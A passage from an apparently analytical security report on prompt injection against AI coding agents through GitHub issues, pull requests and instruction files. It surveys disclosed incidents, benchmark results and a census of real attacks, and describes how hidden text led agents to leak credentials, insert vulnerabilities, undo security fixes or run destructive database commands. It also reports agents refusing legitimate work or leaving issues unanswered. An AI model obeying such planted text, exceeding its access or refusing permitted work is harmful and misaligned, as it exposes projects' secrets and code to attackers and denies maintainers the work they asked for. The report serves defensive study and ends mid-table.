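Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and followed up several times, but got no answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, however, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users hadn't asked for. The version stayed up for about eight hours. The security company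 StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan found no malicious code in the package and calls the actual impact low, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish almost anything.

It isn't certain that the attacker got the token through a malicious issue. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm that the attacker used it. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and then exploited the triage workflow. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes this route only as reported.

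Cline removed its AI triage and said that any future version would be read-only and have no shell. Its publishing jobs no longer use the shared cache or long-lived npm tokens, so an attacker can't steal such a token and use it a week later. Khan suggested publishing nightly versions under a different name, with credentials that have no access to the production package.

These repairs are sensible, but they were hard to foresee from the triage workflow alone. A maintainer checking its permissions would have found a narrow token and no release secrets, and could reasonably have thought the job was safe. Applying least privilege properly also required knowing what the triage job shared with every other job in the repository.

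### RoguePilot and Comment and Control

In early 2026, Orca Security disclosed RoguePilot, an attack on Codespaces, GitHub's cloud workspaces for developers. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, GitHub automatically gave the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt. The workspace contained a token with permission to read and change the repository. Orca Security used a malicious issue to make Copilot leak the token, which was enough to take over the repository.

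A guardrail kept Copilot from creating files outside the project's folder, but Copilot could still reach the token. The attack was a demonstration, and SecurityWeek says GitHub patched the flaw after Orca Security reported it. Orca Security recommends tokens with narrower scope and shorter lifetimes, and advises vendors not to prompt an agent automatically with text from a repository. The second change would be a small inconvenience for the developer, who could still ask Copilot to read the issue after looking at it himself.

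In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University disclosed a group of attacks called Comment and Control. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes successful demonstrations against three agents:

| Agent | Untrusted text | Credentials leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Rated it critical, 9.4 out of 10 |
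| Gemini CLI Action | Fake instructions posted on GitHub | Gemini API key | Paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including a GitHub token | Called it a known architectural limitation, later paid $500 |

The Copilot result weakens the case for relying on the harness. GitHub had hidden sensitive settings from the agent's commands, scanned its output for secrets and put a firewall around its network access. Guan got past all three and extracted the credentials through an ordinary Git push, which a coding agent needs to deliver its work. GitHub now filters HTML comments, which should close the channel Guan used to reach the agent.

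GitHub's security plans from March include secrets restricted to particular uses and a firewall for Actions. Until projects have those, they need to know which versions are unsafe. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or an entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. A project running an old version of one of these agents might have received no warning.

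### GitLost and the read-only agent

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack by the security company Noma on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let teams write automated jobs in plain language for an AI agent to carry out. The agent in the demonstration could read every repository in an organisation, including private ones, and comment on public issues.

Noma opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic process assigned the issue, which started the agent, and the agent copied the introductory document of a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent such leaks, but Levi kept varying the request until the model complied.

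The attack only required the agent to read private material and write a public comment, without a shell, a stolen password or permission to change code. A project that applies least privilege therefore has to limit reading as well as writing. The fix is to restrict the agent to the repository where the issue appeared, or to hold its comments for approval. Restricting it to one repository would stop it from answering questions that depend on private code, and some organisations will have given it wide access for that purpose.

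Restricting who can start the agent would have helped less. In the MCP and RoguePilot demonstrations, and in the attack on Copilot, a trusted user started the agent after a stranger had left the malicious text, so only narrower access or a filter on the text would have helped. Cline's workflow is the clearest case where restricting who can start the agent would have been enough.

### GitInject's live tests

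Disclosed attacks are a poor guide to how often a configuration fails, because researchers publish their successes. *GitInject* also reports failures. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, posts the attack and checks what happened. *GitInject* tested eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Each test was run five times, and on GitHub every test succeeded either all five times or never.

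The researchers compared 69 live tests on real workflows with the predictions of AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's tools. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 attacks that worked and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. Its simulated machine didn't contain the credentials that a real workflow leaves on disk, and it didn't block the connections that a real one blocks. A model's score in a simulation can therefore understate or overstate the risk to a project that uses it.

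Only two of the eleven attacks came through issues. An attempt to steal a token failed against all seven models tested. An attempt to list the owner's private repositories failed against six and succeeded against GPT-4o mini in Cline's workflow, which anyone could start by mentioning the agent in a comment.

The failed attacks in *GitInject* are weak evidence that Anthropic's example triage workflow is safe. The researchers ran it unmodified, and it let any GitHub user start the agent and placed no limit on its tools. Cline's triage workflow had similarly open settings, and Opus 4.5 ran Khan's code there every time. The *GitInject* attacks openly asked for a token or a list of private repositories, while Khan asked the agent to install something. The three Claude models in *GitInject* may have refused because of what the attacks asked for, and a project that copied the example would still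 be exposed to a better-disguised request. Five failures in five attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%.

Example workflows matter because people copy them. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, though that count doesn't show how many had such open settings.

### Configuration against model choice

The most successful attacks in *GitInject* used instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. An outsider adds one to a pull request, and the harness loads it as the project's own guidance before the agent reviews the pull request. An issue can't deliver a file this way, but comparing the two is still useful because the researchers could put the same request in either place while keeping the model fixed.

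| Model | Succeeded in issue or pull request text | Succeeded in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

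The table leaves out the attack that runs up the owner's bill and the tests of GPT-4o mini in Cline's workflow. Seven models followed the instructions in both instruction files. In ten of the 14 matched comparisons for those models, the same request failed when it came in the pull request's description. A model that had learned not to follow outsiders' text still followed it when the harness presented it as the owner's.

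The choice of model also mattered. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the table, including those in files that their harnesses told them to trust. This supports relying on the model, but there were only two instruction-file attacks per model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed both. A team using Sonnet 4.5 could have stopped these attacks by changing models or by keeping outsiders' instruction files away from the agent. Removing the files works whatever they contain, but only if the team knows every kind of file that its harness treats as instructions, and vendors keep adding new kinds.

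Whether an attack works can also depend on the platform. An attack that used a pull request description to request a token from Claude Code failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five runs on Hugging Face, another code-hosting site. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent didn't separate the description from the project's own instructions, but they didn't test this.

They then measured several limits against nine attacks delivered through pull requests, all of which succeeded without a defence:

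| Limit | Review tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the checkout token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent runs | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown limits together | 4 | 2 |
| Those three limits plus trusted authors | 3 | 0 |

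The token setting is a one-line change that had no downside in these tests, so projects have little reason not to use it. Limiting the agent to trusted authors stopped every attack, but that result is less impressive because every attack came from someone outside the trusted list. The rule worked by refusing to serve outsiders, which many open projects can't accept.

Limiting the agent to advice stopped it from merging a bad change by itself, which is what matters most for many projects. The restriction looks useless in the table because the researchers still counted a misleading review or a leaked credential as a successful attack. Restricting tools did nothing against the four of nine attacks that tried to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, since an agent doesn't need a tool to leave something out of a review.

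These results don't apply directly to issues. The researchers also switched the Gemini workflow to a riskier trigger, which Google documents with a warning, because the default trigger doesn't give secrets to workflows started by outsiders' pull requests. A project that kept the default would not have lost its Gemini key this way.

### Whether the agent needs the access

The main objection is that these limits remove what makes a coding agent useful. An agent that repairs bugs has to edit files and run tests, and some tests need a password for a database or a cloud service. Without the password, the agent may hand over a patch it couldn't check.

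Most jobs that involve reading strangers' issues don't involve repairs, though. To label a report or look for duplicates, an agent needs to read the tracker and give a short answer. Nakibly and Babo found that more than half of the attacks in their census targeted projects' own triage, review or continuous-integration agents, and many of those agents could do their work with less access. In *GitInject*, restricting tools prevented the agent from completing one of the five review tasks, the one that needed a shell.

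A repair agent can also work without full access. It can write to a separate branch, as Copilot does, and leave publishing to a job that never reads issues. A project can run the tests that need passwords only after a maintainer has looked at the patch. This slows the work, because the agent can't use those test results to correct its mistakes, but it keeps the passwords away from an agent that has read a stranger's text.

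The key the agent uses to pay for its model is harder to remove than other secrets, because the agent needs it to run. That key was among the credentials leaked in Comment and Control. Google's tool hides the key from the commands it runs, but an instruction-file attack in *GitInject* recovered it from elsewhere on the machine. A project can at least use a separate key for each repository, so that a thief gets only one and the owner can replace it without disrupting the other repositories.

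Least privilege does much less against an issue whose harmful step is the repair itself, like the false Django report, because a repair agent has to be able to change source files. A person must still approve the patch, but might do so because both the complaint and the fix look plausible.

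## Whether a malicious issue can be told from ordinary work

A maintainer reviewing a plausible patch, a model that may refuse a request, and a filter that screens issues all need some recognisable difference between an attack and ordinary work. A closed network or a read-only token doesn't need one, because it blocks honest and malicious requests alike. The three views of defence differ on this point, since refusal and filtering are limited by how reliably that difference can be detected.

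### What the text leaves out

Agents in IssueTrojanBench almost always granted requests for a missing helper package, and such a request reads the same whether a respected developer or the attacker owns the package. Turning off an agent's confirmation prompts makes sense in a disposable test container but is reckless on a developer's laptop. If a reporter suggests deleting a check, the check may be a mistake, or it may be all that keeps a known vulnerability closed, and finding out requires looking at the project's history. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine in development and catastrophic in production.

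An agent can look up facts like these but not the reporter's motives. *When “Correct” Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that an honest developer may copy a bad suggestion from a website into an issue, so that the agent receives the same words an attacker would have written. A filter that reads only the text can't tell these two cases apart. At best it can judge whether the suggestion is dangerous, which is more useful to the project anyway, because a flaw is just as exploitable if an honest person proposed it.

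### Fifty-one false bug reports

The false Django report was one of 51 that Przymus and colleagues created for five Python projects. A small open-weight model that runs on a consumer graphics card wrote them for about $0.0003 each on average. For most of the reports, the model first received relevant code and commits from the project, which helped it imitate a real, slightly annoyed developer.

The researchers gave the reports to SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4. It produced a patch every time, and 46 of the 51 patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

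| Aim of the report | Reports | Attacker's aim achieved | Flagged by best input filter | Failed the project's tests | Security comment from Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waste effort on a pointless change | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attack the automated build system | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Add a vulnerability | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
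| Remove an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 12 | 30 |

The best filter, a short prompt asking OpenAI's o4-mini whether anything about the report looked suspicious, caught 47% of the malicious reports. Purpose-built filters did far worse: Meta's PromptGuard models, which look for prompt injection and jailbreaks, caught three reports between them, and its LlamaGuard models caught none. Most of the reports contained nothing that resembled an injection, so these filters had little to detect.

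The projects' own tests worked best against patches that removed a security fix, catching 7 of 14, probably because developers often add a test along with such a fix. The tests caught none of the 10 attacks on the build system.

CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. A patch that only deletes a check may leave no known flaw for such a scanner to recognise.

Copilot's automated review appears to do much better, with security comments on 30 patches, but comments it rates as low-confidence stay hidden until the reader opens them. The breakdown implies that all the security comments were hidden on at least 14 of the 30 patches, so a maintainer who read only what the page displayed would have seen a warning on at most 16.

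The o4-mini filter and Copilot together caught 35 of the 51 reports, and the tests caught three more. Of the 13 that passed all three checks, eight were meant only to waste effort and five to leave the project with a vulnerability. These totals hold only if someone reads every Copilot comment and acts on it.

A developer and a security specialist also read the reports and found them plausible at first glance, but thought a person who looked more closely could stop most of them. Attempts to attack the build system or add a vulnerability were fairly obvious to someone thinking about security. Requests to undo a fix or make pointless changes were harder to recognise.

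### Patches that fix the bug and add a flaw

Undoing a fix at least leaves a trace in the project's history. An attacker can instead describe a real bug and suggest a dangerous way to fix it. The resulting patch fixes the bug and passes the tests, so it shows the usual signs of good work.

Peng and colleagues first examined patches that agents wrote without an attack. Of those that resolved the issue and passed every test, 4.3% to 6.0% contained a security weakness, depending on the model. They then added a suggestion to each issue, worded like ordinary developer advice about logging or flexibility. One kind of flaw they had in mind was a login function that works correctly but also writes every user's password to a log.

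The researchers tested four models in three agents, for 12 combinations, and gave each combination only issues it had already solved without the attacker's suggestion. An attack counted as successful if the patch still fixed the bug, passed all the tests and contained the intended weakness. All 12 combinations were vulnerable. For weaknesses that expose sensitive information, the attack in OpenHands succeeded in 40.7% of cases with GPT-5 mini and 55.6% with Claude Sonnet 4. The attack worked especially well for this class, so these figures may overstate the danger from the other three, which were database injection, malicious scripts in web pages and execution of an attacker's code.

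These rates aren't directly comparable with the 90% for the false bug reports, because a patch didn't have to pass any tests to count toward that figure. With that requirement, the false reports could have succeeded in at most 39 of 51 cases, or 76%.

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues recorded an agent's work on a clean issue and stopped just before it wrote the patch. They inserted the malicious suggestion near the start of the record and let the model continue. It still wrote vulnerable patches, even though every file it had opened and every command it had run came from the clean session. Those actions alone would have given a monitor no evidence of the attack.

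Both studies used models that are now old. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested a partly newer set of models and found a similar problem. They took 150 repair tasks and wrote five malicious versions of each, one for each type of flaw. They then ran a simple repair agent on the resulting 750 issues with GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and a DeepSeek model. On average, 51.7% of the issues led to a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. The averages for the three models ranged from 48.5% to 54.0%.

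That average may be high for a typical malicious issue, because Trad and colleagues kept only issues in the benchmark that had already led Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert the flaw. But an attacker can select issues the same way, by testing them on any model he likes. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the Opus 5 models, so the rates may not hold for them.

### Refusing honest work

A model could avoid many of these attacks by treating more of what it reads as suspect, but it would then refuse more legitimate work as well. SABER counts these two errors separately. It runs 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and scores them by what they did to the project.

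In 289 of the tasks, a file or a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. Another 186 have no attacker but include a dangerous shortcut, such as clearing a cache that other projects share. In the remaining 241, the request looks reasonable, but something in the project, such as a note in the README, shows that carrying it out would be unsafe.

Hu and colleagues count a run as a safe completion if the agent does the work without causing harm. They give credit for a refusal only when there was no clear, safe way to proceed. Otherwise, they put the refusal in the same category as a failure.

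Claude Opus 4.6 had the best rate of safe completion, at 31.0%. Over all 9,308 runs by the 13 models, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Safe completion | 20.7% |
| Justified refusal | 2.2% |
| Failure or unnecessary refusal | 12.5% |
| Harm, with the task completed | 41.6% |
| Harm, followed by a refusal | 1.1% |
| Harm, without completing the task | 21.9% |

Unnecessary refusals were rare (233 runs), but justified ones were even rarer (206), so models that refused before doing any harm were wrong slightly more often than right. Some models also recognised the danger too late. For example, GPT-5.4 ran a database script that deleted two tables, then inspected the script, identified the data loss and stopped.

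Excluding failures and unnecessary refusals, models did something harmful in 68.3% of runs on tasks without an attacker, nearly as often as on tasks with a planted instruction (70.1%). A destructive command is therefore weak evidence of an attack, because these models often chose one without being told to.

Even with the full record of each run, three auditors sometimes disagreed about what had happened. When they independently sorted 100 runs into the six outcomes, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more closely on whether a run was harmful.

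Every SABER task contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model refuses safe work. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents improve a script for training a machine-learning model, reports such refusals. In preliminary trials in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its workspace for untrusted third-party code. When it did, it called for a malware audit and refused to edit the files, leaving the task undone.

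Kampa and colleagues told every agent in its prompt that the files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal system reminders suggesting otherwise. Opus 4.7 still refused in one of 35 runs. The mention of system reminders suggests that the software around the model may have contributed to such refusals.

The note is an awkward remedy because an attacker would also want to tell an agent that a file is trustworthy and that it should ignore any warnings. The agent has to accept this reassurance from the person running it and reject it from a stranger's issue, so it again faces the difficulty of telling their words apart.

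### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks are rare enough, even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the issues it flags. Przymus and colleagues ran their custom filters on 100 existing issues from the requests project to see how many the filters would flag. Each model answered in free text or in a structured format.

| Filter | Malicious reports flagged (of 51) | Existing issues flagged (of 100) |
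|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, free text | 24 | 3 |
| o4-mini, structured | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free text | 12 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, structured | 10 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini with free-text answers was worse than useless, since it flagged a larger share of the existing issues than of the malicious ones. The o4-mini filter looks respectable, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. (The researchers suspect that the two issues flagged in the structured format may really have been malicious. One asked about bypassing a security measure, and the other contained only a link.)

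Suppose one issue in 1,000 is malicious and a project uses the o4-mini filter with free-text answers. Out of 10,000 issues, ten are malicious, and the filter catches about five of them. It also flags about 300 (3%) of the 9,990 honest issues. Roughly one in 65 flagged issues is therefore an attack.

If a share *r* of issues is malicious, and the filter flags a share *d* of malicious issues and a share *f* of honest ones, the share of alarms that are real is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*). When *r* is small, catching more attacks barely raises that share. If the filter in the example caught all ten, it would still raise about 300 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one honest issue in 2,100. A test on 100 issues is too small to confirm such a low rate, because a filter that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%.

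One in 1,000 is also far higher than the attack rate in the GitHub census, about one in 3.3 million. At the census rate, the same filter would raise about 210,000 false alarms for every attack it caught.

This is a strong argument against automatically rejecting whatever a filter flags, or letting a model refuse issues on suspicion, because nearly all the people turned away would be honest. It is a weaker argument against asking a person to review the flagged issues. A project with 20 new issues a month would get a false alarm about every seven weeks, and reading one more bug report takes little effort. A project with 1,000 new issues a month would get about 30 false alarms a month, and its maintainers might soon stop reading them carefully.

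### Reviewing the finished change

Checks on the finished patch do much better under the same arithmetic. The reviewer only has to judge whether the change is safe, not whether the reporter was malicious, and unsafe changes are far more common than attacks. Peng and colleagues found weaknesses in roughly 5% of working patches when nobody had attacked the agent. Suppose a reviewer catches 47% of vulnerable patches and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 patches at that rate, the reviewer would flag about 24 of the 50 vulnerable ones and 29 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly half of the flagged patches would be vulnerable.

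Current tools may not perform well against deliberate attacks. In the study by Trad and colleagues, the code scanner Semgrep flagged between 31.6% and 39.6% of the vulnerable patches that passed the tests, depending on the model that wrote them. Another scanner, Bandit, flagged at most 13.2%.

The researchers also measured accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classified correctly:

| What the detector examined | Average accuracy |
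|---|---|
| The issue, read by a language model | 62.3% |
| The patch, checked by code scanners | 39.4% |
| The patch, read by a language model | 55.4% |
| The issue and the patch, with scanner findings | 65.9% |

Language models were better at telling malicious issues from ordinary work when they read the issue than when they read the patch, perhaps because the issue asked for the dangerous code in plain words. They did best when they read both, though they still got about a third of the cases wrong. This is a reason to show reviewers the issue alongside the patch.

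*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also notes that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the patch if both use the same model. A model that was convinced by a reporter's reasons for deleting a check could well be convinced again when it reviews the patch. Using a different model should help, though two models can still make the same mistake.

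Human reviewers don't share a model's blind spots, but *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that people typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output. In 41% of cases, the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code. Users who delegate the most also have the most to check, because code left almost entirely to the agent introduced vulnerabilities, as measured by Semgrep, at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

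*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) provides some evidence on how carefully projects check. The study examined 4,022 pull requests written by coding agents and found that 38.9% contained at least one security smell, a pattern that suggests a possible weakness. Most of these smells concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and services a project relies on.

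Before the code was merged, automated and human review together missed 81.1% of the genuine passwords and keys written directly into it. These should be among the easier flaws to catch, because a reviewer can notice a key without understanding the program. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to do better with a deleted line whose purpose they would have to look up.

Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may be becoming less vigilant. The 81.1% figure isn't enough to establish this without a comparable one from before agents, since people have long overlooked keys in code. The agents' human collaborators also introduced most of the secrets (67.6%). None of these cases involved an attacker trying to mislead the reviewer, which would presumably make review harder.

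A project can help reviewers by supplying facts that the issue leaves out. Przymus and colleagues recommend recording which issue led to each patch, along with the filters' results for that issue, so that a reviewer knows when a stranger proposed the change. They also suggest project rules such as never reversing a fix for a published vulnerability. A script could enforce part of that rule by comparing the lines a patch deletes with those that earlier security fixes added. This check would probably have caught the Django patch, regardless of how reasonable the complaint sounded. It would also flag some legitimate rewrites of the same code, which a maintainer would also have good reason to read closely.

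## How often attackers try this, and how current models respond

How many of a filter's alarms are false depends on how often strangers attack. The only large count for GitHub is a census that Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, finished in November 2026. They found 43 attacks among 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. When they replayed those attacks against five current models, four never did what the attacker wanted. Both results are much more reassuring than IssueTrojanBench's 66.5%, but most of the attacks in the census were cruder than the benchmark's.

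### From 142.7 million items to 43 attacks

About two thirds of the items come from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests that people and bots created on GitHub from June to September 2026. Items from earlier months, and all comments, come from GH Archive, a public GitHub record with large gaps. In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% as many issues as the complete collection.

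| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| The item contains hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model flags the text as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text doesn't come entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| A human reviewer confirms that it addresses an AI agent | 2,281 |
| The reviewer classes it as an attack | 43 |

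The template check removed 60% of what the two models had kept. Many projects have a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies it into each new item. A single request for AI agents to identify themselves can therefore appear in hundreds of pull requests, where it looks as if each contributor had hidden it. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and discarded the matches.

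They reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. Most of those they rejected were notes to human readers, owners testing their own agents, or markers that only ordinary software reads. They also set aside 30 items that tried to inject commands into a workflow's shell without involving an AI agent. Attackers hid this older kind of attack in issues nearly as often as they hid instructions for agents.

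The reviewers counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person or project. A maintainer may tell the project's own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it, even if the wording is almost identical.

### Why automatic searches misled

Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 typical attack phrases. After removing the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, they had 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. Of the false positives, 53 used the phrase as ordinary English, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or cleans up such attacks. A phrase search also misses attacks in unfamiliar wording or other languages.

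The language models' attack label was no more reliable. Of the 5,251 items that reached human review, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those were among the 43 attacks in the final count. Another 830 weren't findings of any kind, and 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, whose commanding tone resembles that of an attack. The model had labelled the other 11 real attacks as text that merely steers what an agent writes. The census doesn't identify them, but they may be the 11 copies of the bait issue in which agents were asked to star and follow an account, since that request looks more like self-promotion than theft.

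The automatic label put the number of attacks at 24 times the true figure and still missed a quarter of the real ones. Even after the template check, it produced about 31 false alarms for each attack it caught. The reviewers had more information than the models, which saw only the title, the hidden text, and a few facts about the author and repository. The reviewers could also read the visible report and the project's code, and look up who had posted the report.

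Human review can correct false alarms, but it can't recover attacks that the models had already filtered out, so the figure of 43 is a minimum even for hidden text.

### Targets, aims and persistence

Of the 43 attacks, 24 (56%) addressed a particular agent that the project runs: 17 were aimed at triage agents, five at continuous-integration agents and two at review agents. Nineteen attacks (44%) were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search-software company Elastic, all of which adopted AI triage and review early and in public. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, as the one on gemini-cli did, so the attackers had probably read the workflow first.

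The bait issue distorts these shares, because one account posted all eleven copies on a single day in its own repositories. Of the other 32 attacks, three quarters addressed a project's own agent, 59% were in the six companies' projects, and only five were attempts to put the agent to work on something else.

The average of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide to the risk to a prominent project. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the numbers show roughly how many items arrived between attacks. In gemini-cli, the first recorded attack was #21573, in March 2026. Three more had followed by #28901, in August, a rate of about one in 2,400 items. In microsoft/agent-framework, three attacks arrived within 173 consecutive numbers in July. These stretches begin and end with an attack, which exaggerates the rate, and the two projects are among the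 worst hit. Still, gemini-cli's rate is more than a thousand times the GitHub average and fairly close to the one in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example of a filter's false alarms.

Attacks also tend to stay online. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, the hidden text was intact in 34 of the 43 items, eight items were gone, and one had changed. Seven of the missing items were copies of the bait issue, which their author had removed along with the repositories. Microsoft's wassette was the only attacked project to delete an attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but a closed issue keeps its text, so an agent that searches old reports for duplicates can still read it.

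### Projects' own hidden markers

Attacks made up only 2% of the 2,281 findings. About 16% steered what someone's AI writes, for example by asking Copilot to review in Japanese. Another 15% restricted agents, often by telling them to leave the human contributor's part of a form alone. The remaining two thirds (1,519 findings in 178 projects) were messages from projects to their own agents.

In one project, aidevops, several AI workers choose from the same list of issues. A worker posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If another worker's claim came first, it leaves the issue alone. In Chained, another project, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which Copilot agent should get an issue. Findings of hidden text like this rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September, which accounts for nearly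 all the growth in hidden text for AI agents over those months.

Anyone who can comment can type such a marker. If the agent or script that reads a marker doesn't check who posted it, an outsider could claim an issue to keep the project's workers away from it, or record an approval that nobody gave. Attackers have the most reason to forge the 47 markers that record approvals or bypassed checks.

Nakibly and Babo didn't check whether the readers verify the author, so it is unknown how many of these projects are vulnerable. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker; the false note in agent-framework used a format its author had invented.

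### Replaying the attacks against current models

The census doesn't record what happened when an agent read the posts. To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to three Anthropic models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra).

Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted. For an attack on a triage agent, for example, the model received a short prompt asking it to label the issue, followed by the issue's title and raw text. It could ask to run a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. The tools were mock-ups that only recorded requests, and the model gave only one response.

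As a control, the researchers also ran every item with its HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in all. A model might list a directory because its task calls for it, so an action counted as compliance only if the model took it when the hidden text was present and not when it was removed.

| Model | Complied (of 43) | Named the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with HTML comments removed |
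|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks (19%), one of them only in part. In one attack on openai/codex, its output included a request to contact the attacker's server and print the machine's environment variables, which often contain secrets. It complied with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, four of the 19 attempts at theft, and none of the 16 side jobs.

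Luna failed against seven of the 17 attacks on triage agents (41%) and only one other attack. This matters because projects tend to choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue. Haiku 5.5 is also small but never complied, so a project can't judge a model's resistance from its size alone.

Forged verdicts may have worked better because following them is close to the agent's normal job. A triage agent is supposed to apply labels, so an instruction to apply a particular label stands out less than an instruction to print an access token. The sample is too small for much confidence in this, especially since three of the eight forgeries were in the same repository on the same day.

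The clean scores also don't rule out occasional compliance. A model that complied 7% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 43 independent attacks without a failure. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the eleven copies of the bait issue are hardly independent.

### Resistance without an answer

Opus 5.5 never obeyed an attacker, but it gave no answer in 22 of 43 runs. Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 runs. An empty answer blocks the attack, but it also leaves the issue without a label. If a deployed agent behaved the same way, an outsider could often make it skip a report by adding suspicious hidden text.

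Even with the HTML comments removed, Opus gave no answer in six runs and Sonnet in four, apparently because of something in the visible text. Six in 43 isn't an estimate of how often Opus would refuse ordinary issues, since all of these items came from people who were attacking agents. The replay also doesn't show whether the model declined or a safety filter around it cut off the response, so it's unclear how much of the result to credit to the model's training.

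Across the five models, 42 of 215 responses to the raw text pointed out the injection, compared with one explicit warning in 175 attacks in CodeIPI. Haiku and Sonnet often did so while finishing the legitimate task, which is the best outcome for a maintainer, who gets the label and learns about the attack. Opus pointed out none of the injections, so a maintainer relying on it would have had no warning. The overall improvement over CodeIPI may come from newer models or from attacks that were easier to notice.

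No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost guaranteed, because the census included only attacks hidden in HTML comments.

### Why IssueTrojanBench found so much more compliance

Even Luna's 19% is far below the 66.5% in IssueTrojanBench. The two experiments have little in common beyond the use of malicious issues:

| | IssueTrojanBench | Replay of the 43 attacks |
|---|---|---|
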